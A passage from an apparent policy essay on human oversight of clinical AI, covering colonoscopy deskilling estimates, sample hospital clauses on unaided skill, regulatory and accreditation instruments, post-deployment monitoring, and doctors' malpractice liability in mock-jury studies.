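Suppose AI raises the adenoma detection rate from 28 to 33.6 per cent, an increase of one fifth, as in the pooled analysis of 28 trials. A clinic that switched the software off would then miss adenomas in about six more patients per 100 colonoscopies. Collecting the 820 unaided colonoscopies for one monitoring period would mean missing them in about 46 more patients.

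Many of these would be very small adenomas, which are less dangerous. The figures for experienced doctors in Norway also suggest that AI adds nothing for experts. A hospital could therefore start by checking whether its own experienced doctors detect more with the software on. If they don't, they can practise without it without making patients worse off.

Where AI does help, the same figures imply that a clinic that switches the software off for 10 of every 100 patients misses adenomas in an average of 0.56 of them. To make up for this, the practice would have to raise detection among the other 90 to at least 0.62 percentage points above what it would otherwise have been. This small improvement might well happen if practice keeps doctors searching the whole picture, but the colonoscopy studies do not show whether it does.

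Breakdowns alone would not justify practising without the software. If the software were unavailable for one patient in 100, preventing a six-point fall in unaided skill would save 0.06 detections per 100 patients, about a ninth of the number lost through the practice. The gains would match the losses only if the software were unavailable for about 9 per cent of patients. In colonoscopy, the better reason for clinicians to practise is to stay good at checking the software when it is running. Breakdowns would be a stronger reason to practise a skill that saves lives within minutes.

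Cognitive forcing might avoid most of the downside here too if, before the doctor moved the camera out of each part of the bowel, the software showed her anything she had missed there. However, the examination would take longer.

### A sample clause on skill

This second clause is also the author's illustration, and its numbers are placeholders:

> A hospital that uses an AI system for a task involving a protected skill must measure how well its clinicians do that task unaided, before it introduces the system and every year afterwards. In at least 100 cases a year, each clinician who oversees the system must record her own findings before she sees its output. If the department's unaided performance falls by more than five percentage points, the hospital must increase unaided practice and test again within six months. A clinician who fails an individual test must do the task under supervision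 until she passes.

Many hospitals have used AI for years and can no longer measure how their clinicians performed before they adopted it. Those clinicians would need to be measured against a fixed standard instead, as would trainees.

A clinician could satisfy the requirement for 100 cases by quickly recording "nothing found" and waiting for the AI. The hospital could discourage this by comparing her first answers with the final diagnoses. It could also check how long she looked, though taking longer does not necessarily mean she was careful. The hospital could also choose only easy patients for the unaided cases. Random selection would prevent this, but doctors should still be able to exclude a patient for whom the AI is especially important.

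The five-point threshold would be unreliable for a small department. If it did 200 unaided colonoscopies a year and nothing changed, chance alone would produce an apparent fall of at least five points about 13 per cent of the time. A rule could let such departments combine several years of results or use a shared set of recorded cases.

Clinicians may object to the last sentence of the clause. The WMA says that hospitals must not repurpose data about clinicians to penalise them, and may use identifiable data only for purposes to which the clinicians have agreed. Doctors have good reason to fear that an employer might use a noisy score to get rid of someone. But if nobody can act on a bad result, the test doesn't protect patients. One compromise would be to use data from daily work only to assess the department as a whole and to give each doctor private feedback, and to restrict a doctor's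 work only after she fails a separate test with enough cases to be fair.

### Which body could impose each duty

No regulator could enforce both clauses alone. The duties would have to go into different instruments, each with its own limits.

| Instrument | Oversight | Skill | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device labelling | State the AI's known errors and how often users caught them in tests | Warn of possible skill loss and explain how to work without the device | Does not bind the clinician |
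| Post-market surveillance | Report accuracy and override rates for each version | Report any decline in users' unaided results | The maker depends on hospitals for the data |
| Licensing | Make real review a professional duty | Require supervised practice after a long period without unaided work | Boards seldom see daily performance |
| Recertification | Test whether doctors spot wrong AI advice | Include a section without AI | Written questions cannot test manual skill |
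| Hospital accreditation | Inspect review times, authority and test results | Inspect baselines and records of unaided practice | Clinics outside the scheme escape |
| Payment | Pay for AI-assisted work only if the clinician reviewed it | Avoid paying less for unaided work | May reward clicks instead of thought |

Accreditation suits most of the clauses' requirements because hospitals control the software, the timetable and the records. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. Its seven elements include governance, training and the monitoring of AI tools. The guidance warns that over-reliance could diminish human judgement, but it does not recommend that hospitals test how well clinicians catch errors or whether they can still work unaided.

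In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification based on this guidance. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the scheme is voluntary and certifies the hospital, not its AI products. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) says assessors may check for written policies on permitted uses, plans to reduce bias, and staff training. William Walders, the commission's chief digital and information officer, told Healthcare Dive that organisations could adopt it however mature their governance was. The scheme is therefore a good way to spread basic precautions, but a hospital could probably earn the certificate without knowing whether its doctors ever catch a mistake. The commission could first add a test of oversight to the voluntary scheme, then move it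 into ordinary accreditation if it proved workable.

Medical boards already have a basis for acting to preserve physicians' skills. FSMB's 2024 policy states that physicians have a duty to maintain the skill needed for safe care, and it lists "skill degradation" among the harms of over-reliance. As a remedy, it recommends education about AI but not practice without it. Each state board can adopt or ignore the policy, which is only guidance. FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026) announces a group that will draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular emphasis on AI that works with little or no physician supervision. The group's remit includes practitioners' qualifications and oversight responsibilities, so it could propose a duty to maintain certain unaided skills.

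Such a duty would have a precedent in how medical boards handle doctors who return after time away. In 2025, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) adopted a report on re-entry to practice. A board might reason that an endoscopist who has not searched for polyps without AI in three years has been away from part of her job, even if she has worked every day.

Specialty boards, which certify doctors in fields such as cardiology, test them most directly at the start of their careers. The American Board of Medical Specialties sets common standards for 24 of these boards. A February 2026 draft of its *Standards for Initial Certification* (2026) does not mention AI by name, but it limits assistance in examinations to what the board provides or approves. Under the draft, new specialists would therefore have to pass without AI unless their board allowed it.

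Later checks are less strict about this. ABMS's *Standards for Continuing Certification* (2021), which took effect in 2024, describe certification as showing that a doctor can provide safe care "independently". In context, that most naturally means without a supervisor, so a doctor who relies heavily on software might still meet the standard.

The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) lets doctors recertify through an open-book series of questions called the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment. ABIM's *Internal Medicine Board Meeting Summary Spring 2026* (2026) says that doctors may consult any resource they would use in practice, except another person. That wording appears to allow AI reference tools. McDonald (2026), in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment*, reminded doctors that they had agreed not to reproduce the board's questions, but the board would find it hard to detect a doctor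 who described a question to a chatbot in her own words.

The American Board of Internal Medicine's open-book assessment is a fair test of how doctors work, since few practise without looking things up. But it cannot show whether someone has lost the ability to reason without AI. Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM* reports that 80 per cent of the board's doctors chose it over the traditional ten-year examination, so it now matters more than that examination. The assessment also covers gastroenterology, but answering questions does not show whether a doctor can still spot a polyp. The board could add a short closed-book section and, for procedures, accept the results of hospital tests that doctors take without AI.

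Payment is the least developed of these instruments. The WMA opposes making AI use a condition of reimbursement, but its position would still let insurers set conditions for clinics that choose to use AI. Insurers could also unintentionally discourage unaided practice. If an insurer paid $50 extra for each colonoscopy with AI, a department that did 1,000 a year without it would forgo $50,000. The insurer could avoid this by also paying the extra amount when the doctor searches first and sees the software's output afterwards.

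## What the cases share and what no rule covers

Most rules on medical AI specify who must oversee it and when, but few require anyone to measure whether the oversight works.

| Rule | Who must oversee or do the task | When | Is effectiveness measured? | Is unaided skill protected? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for devices from August 2028 | Competent, trained people whom the hospital assigns | While the system is in use | No | No | Notified bodies and national authorities |
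| US exemption for decision support | Nobody, though a professional must be able to review the reasons | Before she relies on the advice | No | No | FDA, if the software does not qualify |
| US autonomous retinal test | Nobody checks the image | Not applicable | Accuracy tested before sale | No | FDA |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed, competent professional | Before an insurer denies or modifies care | No | No | State insurance regulators |
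| Utah's prescription renewals | Physicians | Before the prescription goes out, later afterwards, then by sample | Only how often AI and physicians agree | No | Utah's AI office |
| UK staged authorisation (proposed) | Clinicians at partner hospitals | In the early stages | Undecided | Not in the published accounts | Presumably the MHRA |
| US airline flying | Pilots | Throughout the flight | Simulator checks | Yes | FAA |
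| US mammography | A qualified doctor | At every reading | Clinics calculate results, with no pass mark | Partly, since readings with AI count | FDA |
| English breast screening | Two readers | At every mammogram | Yearly audit and test cases | Partly, since readings with AI count | The screening programme |
| US cervical smears | A screener who has passed a test | At every slide | Yearly test | Yes, though the test is small | Federal laboratory regulators |

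The last four rules were developed for people who did the task themselves, sometimes badly, so lawmakers had a reason to measure their performance. Lawmakers who write rules for AI have seldom thought to test the person they add as a safeguard. Enforcement also differs. The FAA can ground a pilot and the FDA can close a mammography clinic, but most bodies that enforce the AI rules could not stop an individual doctor from working.

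Even the older rules mostly leave out the ability to catch a machine's mistakes, which oversight depends on. The rules for pilots come closest to covering it, because pilots train with false airspeed readings. A mammogram reader could meet every requirement in the table without anyone ever showing her a case that her software got wrong.

Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls the wider problem an "accountability vacuum". Often somebody has the power to validate, monitor or correct an AI system, but no one is clearly responsible for doing so. Agyei adds that the term does not mean the law is wholly absent.

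### Oversight after the software goes live

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch.

The title of Yesil's post claims more than this evidence can support. The post does not name the review, so readers cannot check how it selected the 12 studies. A hospital may also have had a mechanism that the published paper left out. Even if the 12 were a random sample and reported everything, a count of zero would be compatible with about one deployment in five having formal oversight. Still, such mechanisms are probably uncommon, because the Joint Commission's certification is voluntary and the EU's monitoring duty does not apply to medical devices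 until 2028.

*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of earlier reviews, warns regulators and purchasers that market authorisation does not by itself show that a product is safe in their own setting. It argues that researchers have sufficiently shown that monitoring is desirable and should now work out how to do it. They need to establish which results should trigger action, how to audit an AI when the true diagnosis arrives late or rarely, and how to measure over-reliance and deskilling alongside accuracy. Without a threshold for action, a hospital that logged every override for a year would have little idea what rate should cause concern.

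Some faults are almost impossible to see without monitoring across patients. One of Agyei's documented cases is an algorithm that estimated patients' risk from their costs and disadvantaged Black patients. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have had little chance of noticing this.

### Hospitals without the staff or the data

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises an argument by W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor who co-wrote *Humans in the Loop*. He describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where its makers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Local testing can reveal this kind of fault, but Price points out that many smaller or underfunded hospitals lack the expertise, equipment and staff for it, so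 the work falls to clinicians, who have little time.

More money would only partly solve this, because a small hospital also sees too few patients. Detecting a four-point shift in the heart software's readings took about 100 scans after the update. A hospital that does 50 scans a week would reach that number in two weeks, while one that does five would need 20 weeks.

Official guidance tends to give small organisations the task anyway. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) tells clinicians that smaller organisations "may need to establish appropriate governance and processes". The problem may be worse in poorer countries. Lunde (2026) reports in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that FDA clearance often enables worldwide use, and warns about tools that arrive without validation on local patients.

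Hospitals and makers disagree about who should monitor AI tools. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that American hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, because opaque systems make flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's risk. Both positions are understandable, but if both prevailed, lower-risk tools at a small hospital might go unmonitored. A regional service could pool results from many such hospitals, and Price's proposal that experts audit random samples would suit that arrangement.

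### Chatbots outside device rules

Whether device law applies to a product depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Companies do not normally market general-purpose chatbots for diagnosis, so a doctor who asks one about a patient's rash is probably using a product that no device regulator has assessed. As of June 2026, the FDA had apparently authorised no generative AI device, so American doctors who put clinical questions to language models were using tools without device authorisation.

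It is hard to tell how often this happens. Most doctors in the Wolters Kluwer survey reported using generative AI weekly, but that includes using it for letters and summaries.

Australia's government has noticed the gap. *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), a review published by its device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, highlights health products that fall outside the agency's rules. It discusses responding with economy-wide AI guardrails that would set requirements before and after sale.

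Such guardrails could make chatbots more reliable but would not create oversight of how doctors use them. The maker may not know that the person asking is a doctor with a real patient, and the hospital may not know that she asked. If the answer is wrong, the patient's record does not have to show that a chatbot was involved, so nobody can count the errors. The EU's AI literacy duty covers such use but is too weak to change this.

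Practice law and hospital rules are more promising, because they bind the doctor whatever tool she uses. A hospital could supply an approved model that keeps a log, and require staff to note in the record when an AI's advice influenced a decision. A complete ban would be simpler to write, but doctors might get around it by using their own phones.

### Trainees who never learn the task

Rules that check for a decline in skill cannot protect trainees who have always had AI. Entry requirements could, but so far they mostly don't. The American mammography rules require a doctor to do supervised readings before she works alone, but their wording doesn't require her to do any of them without AI.

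The evidence does not yet justify keeping AI away from trainees, and the small comparison by Orzeszko and colleagues provides some evidence against it. A more modest rule would require trainees to pass a test without AI before they first work alone. The test would protect patients and show whether never-skilling is happening.

Waiting for better evidence is risky because trainees become teachers. If careers last 30 years and every new doctor from now on trains with AI, half of all doctors will have trained that way within 15 years. If a hospital discovered only then that these doctors lacked the unaided skill, it would have far fewer people able to teach it.

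### The doctor as liability sink

A patient harmed through any of these gaps may still sue, and the doctor is the obvious defendant. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, warn that oversight duties can turn the doctor into a "liability sponge" (others say "liability sink"), who absorbs blame that partly belongs to others. They imagine a clinic that buys an accurate AI, for instance to detect sepsis early. The clinic asks its physicians only to check the output, and gives them more patients because checking is quick. Most of the physicians would probably end up accepting whatever the AI suggests. After an error, the record would show that a physician approved the decision, although the clinic designed the workflow and another company built the AI.

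A contract can make this worse. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors, so the promise of human oversight protected the company without helping the patient.

People seem inclined to blame the doctor in any event. Johns Hopkins researchers found that physicians were consistently seen as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators (cited in Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). Radiologists are divided. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm from AI, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

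### How mock juries treat a doctor who overrules AI

Bettelheim's article appeared in November 2026, but its main figures come from an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in June 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the design. More than 1,300 members of the public considered two lawsuits against a radiologist, one for missing a brain bleed and one for missing a chest abnormality that led to the patient's death. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five conditions. One left out AI. In the others, the AI had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned its error rates.

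In the brain bleed case, just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when there was no AI. Half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent did when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. In the chest case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the radiologist had disagreed with a correct AI.

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. Jurors were about 17 percentage points more likely to find against her when she had overruled a correct AI than when she had worked alone. When she had agreed with a wrong AI, they were no more likely to find against her than when she had worked alone, and may have been less likely. This is a problem for any rule that asks doctors to exercise independent judgement, because doctors who wrongly overrule an AI may face a greater risk of liability.

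However, this pressure mainly discourages her from dismissing the AI's alarms. If the AI flags a bleed that she cannot see, dismissing it is legally risky and ordering another scan is safe. If the AI reports nothing and she sees a bleed, the experiment's results give her no reason to keep quiet. Fear of a lawsuit would therefore weaken her more as a check on false alarms than on missed disease. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, worries about this kind of "defensive medicine", with its extra scans, costs and anxiety for patients.

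Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they were told the AI's error rates. When the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong, only a third sided with the patient. Real jurors would need this information even more, because nobody sues over the false alarms that a radiologist correctly dismissed, so jurors never see them.

A change in routine may help too. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment by some of the same researchers, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. It used 282 mock jurors and the same brain bleed. The radiologist read the scan either once, after the AI had flagged it, or twice, before and after the AI flagged it. According to the abstract of *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors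 (74.7 per cent) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 per cent) after two.

The second figure is close to the 56 per cent for a radiologist without AI, so reading first seems to remove most of the penalty. The experiment cannot separate the effects of reading first and reading twice. More importantly, jurors' approval does not make a routine safer. In Marburg, cognitive forcing did not help participants catch the AI's errors, so a hospital might adopt it for legal protection without missing fewer bleeds.

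### When overruling AI costs a doctor nothing

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) found in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that overruling AI does not always count against a doctor. They repeated an American experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) and extended it to Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the physician had either followed or overruled it. Participants rated how reasonable the physician's decision was from 1 to 7.

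| Who judged | Standard advice, followed | Standard advice, overruled | Nonstandard advice, followed | Nonstandard advice, overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public (1,202) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German doctors (248) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |
| German public (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |

(The paper prints the German doctors' 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a slip.)

All three groups thought worse of a physician who overruled standard advice, since she had both rejected the AI and departed from normal care. When the AI's advice was nonstandard, they rated following and overruling it similarly. So a doctor who overrules AI to give ordinary treatment seems fairly safe, at least with the American public. For the German doctors, the evidence is weaker than the paper's word "equivalent" suggests. The 90 per cent confidence interval includes a penalty of up to 0.67 points for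 overruling nonstandard advice, nearly as large as their 0.72-point penalty for overruling standard advice.

The experiment used a single story. The German doctors came from academic hospitals and may have had little experience as court experts. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the Americans for not finishing or for failing attention checks, although real juries probably include some people who would do the same.

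Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not be a barrier to using AI. The same findings are less reassuring for oversight. In radiology, a doctor who disagrees with the AI about whether a shadow is a bleed has no equivalent of a standard dose to fall back on.

Monitoring could add to the pressure. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions permanently store the AI's findings with the images. A hospital needs such records, and logs of overrides, to learn whether its doctors catch the AI's errors. But a patient's lawyer could use them to show that the doctor ignored a warning. Lawmakers could keep records made for quality monitoring out of court, as many American states do with hospitals' peer reviews. That would encourage honest logging, but it would deny some injured patients useful evidence.

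### Moving responsibility to makers and hospitals

The American Medical Association has been campaigning for doctors to bear less of the liability when clinical AI harms patients. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The association argues that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against harm from AI when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief also criticises vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover a vendor's legal losses.

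In November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to shield physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular product would be responsible for harm caused by its errors. One of the association's examples is an AI that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results that the physician cannot verify.

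That example is persuasive, but a broad shield could make oversight worse. If the law protected doctors only when they followed the AI, they would have even more incentive to agree with it. The shield would have to cover reasonable overrides too, as California's AB 2575 would for employees. A doctor who cannot be sued also has less reason to look carefully at the scan.

Patients might find a company harder to sue than a doctor. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. But he also listed difficulties, such as proving fault inside an opaque model and dividing blame when several parties built it. Compulsory insurance would ensure that there was money to pay a successful claim, but it would not make the claim easier to prove.

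Each party could instead be responsible for what it controlled. In the sepsis example of Giorgetti and colleagues, the maker would be liable for an undisclosed weakness or a faulty update. The clinic would be liable for a workload that left no time to check. The physician would be liable if she had the time and data to check but did not. Courts can already divide liability among several parties, but Giorgetti and colleagues fear that the human may still bear more than her share. A statute could help by preventing makers from using a licence term like the one in Alabama to escape liability.

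### What the human is for once AI diagnoses better

The blame a doctor should carry depends on her role. Most oversight rules assume her role is to catch the AI's errors, but that assumption is harder to justify as AI becomes more accurate than she is.

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School give her a different role in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. But they argue that choosing what to do next has no single correct answer, because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. For example, an AI might rightly recommend a blood thinner to prevent a stroke, but the patient might be a frail woman who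 falls often and fears a bleed more than a stroke. They write that departing from the textbook can be good medicine, and that "someone must answer for that deviation".

Parsons and Rodman therefore see accountability as the clinician's lasting role, provided she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in its outcome. In their view, someone who must answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences.

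If Parsons and Rodman are right, doctors could still be needed even if AI knew more than they do. Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, reports a public dispute around the start of October over whether AI does know more. A day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions, the American Medical Association and five specialty societies objected that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise.

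But having a stake does not always improve a decision. The mock-jury studies suggest that a radiologist who expects to answer for a mistake may order scans that her patient does not need. Diagnosis and treatment are also hard to separate. To decide whether the frail patient should risk a bleed, the doctor needs to know how likely a stroke is, and she cannot weigh that risk sensibly if she does not know when to doubt the AI's estimate. Without some diagnostic skill, she could end up as the liability sink again, even if her new role sounds better.

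Price draws nearly the opposite lesson from clinicians' limits. In the short term, he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, narrow roles, with training and support. In the long term, he wants the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI to evaluate how systems perform with minimal clinician oversight, so that they can work where medical expertise is scarce. This could help a clinic with no radiologist. But it depends on a kind of testing few devices have had, and random audits would find a fault only after it had affected some patients.

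The three positions would justify different rules. If the doctor's role is to catch errors, the law should include clauses like the two samples on oversight and skill, with an exception where tests show that her review makes results worse.

If a clinician's role is to weigh the patient's circumstances and answer for the decision, she does not have to reread every scan. The law should instead require her to discuss the options with the patient and record why they chose one, and it should give her the authority to depart from the AI's recommendation. Tests of her skill would focus on judging risks and recognising when a diagnosis is doubtful. She would be liable for the choice of treatment, and the AI's maker would be liable for a diagnosis she had no reasonable way to check.

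If regulators followed Price, they would demand much stronger evidence before letting an AI work alone, and then pay for independent audits. Only the auditors and a small reserve of clinicians would need to keep the skill of doing the work without AI. The AI's makers and the organisations that deployed it would have to be liable, since no clinician would have approved the individual decision.
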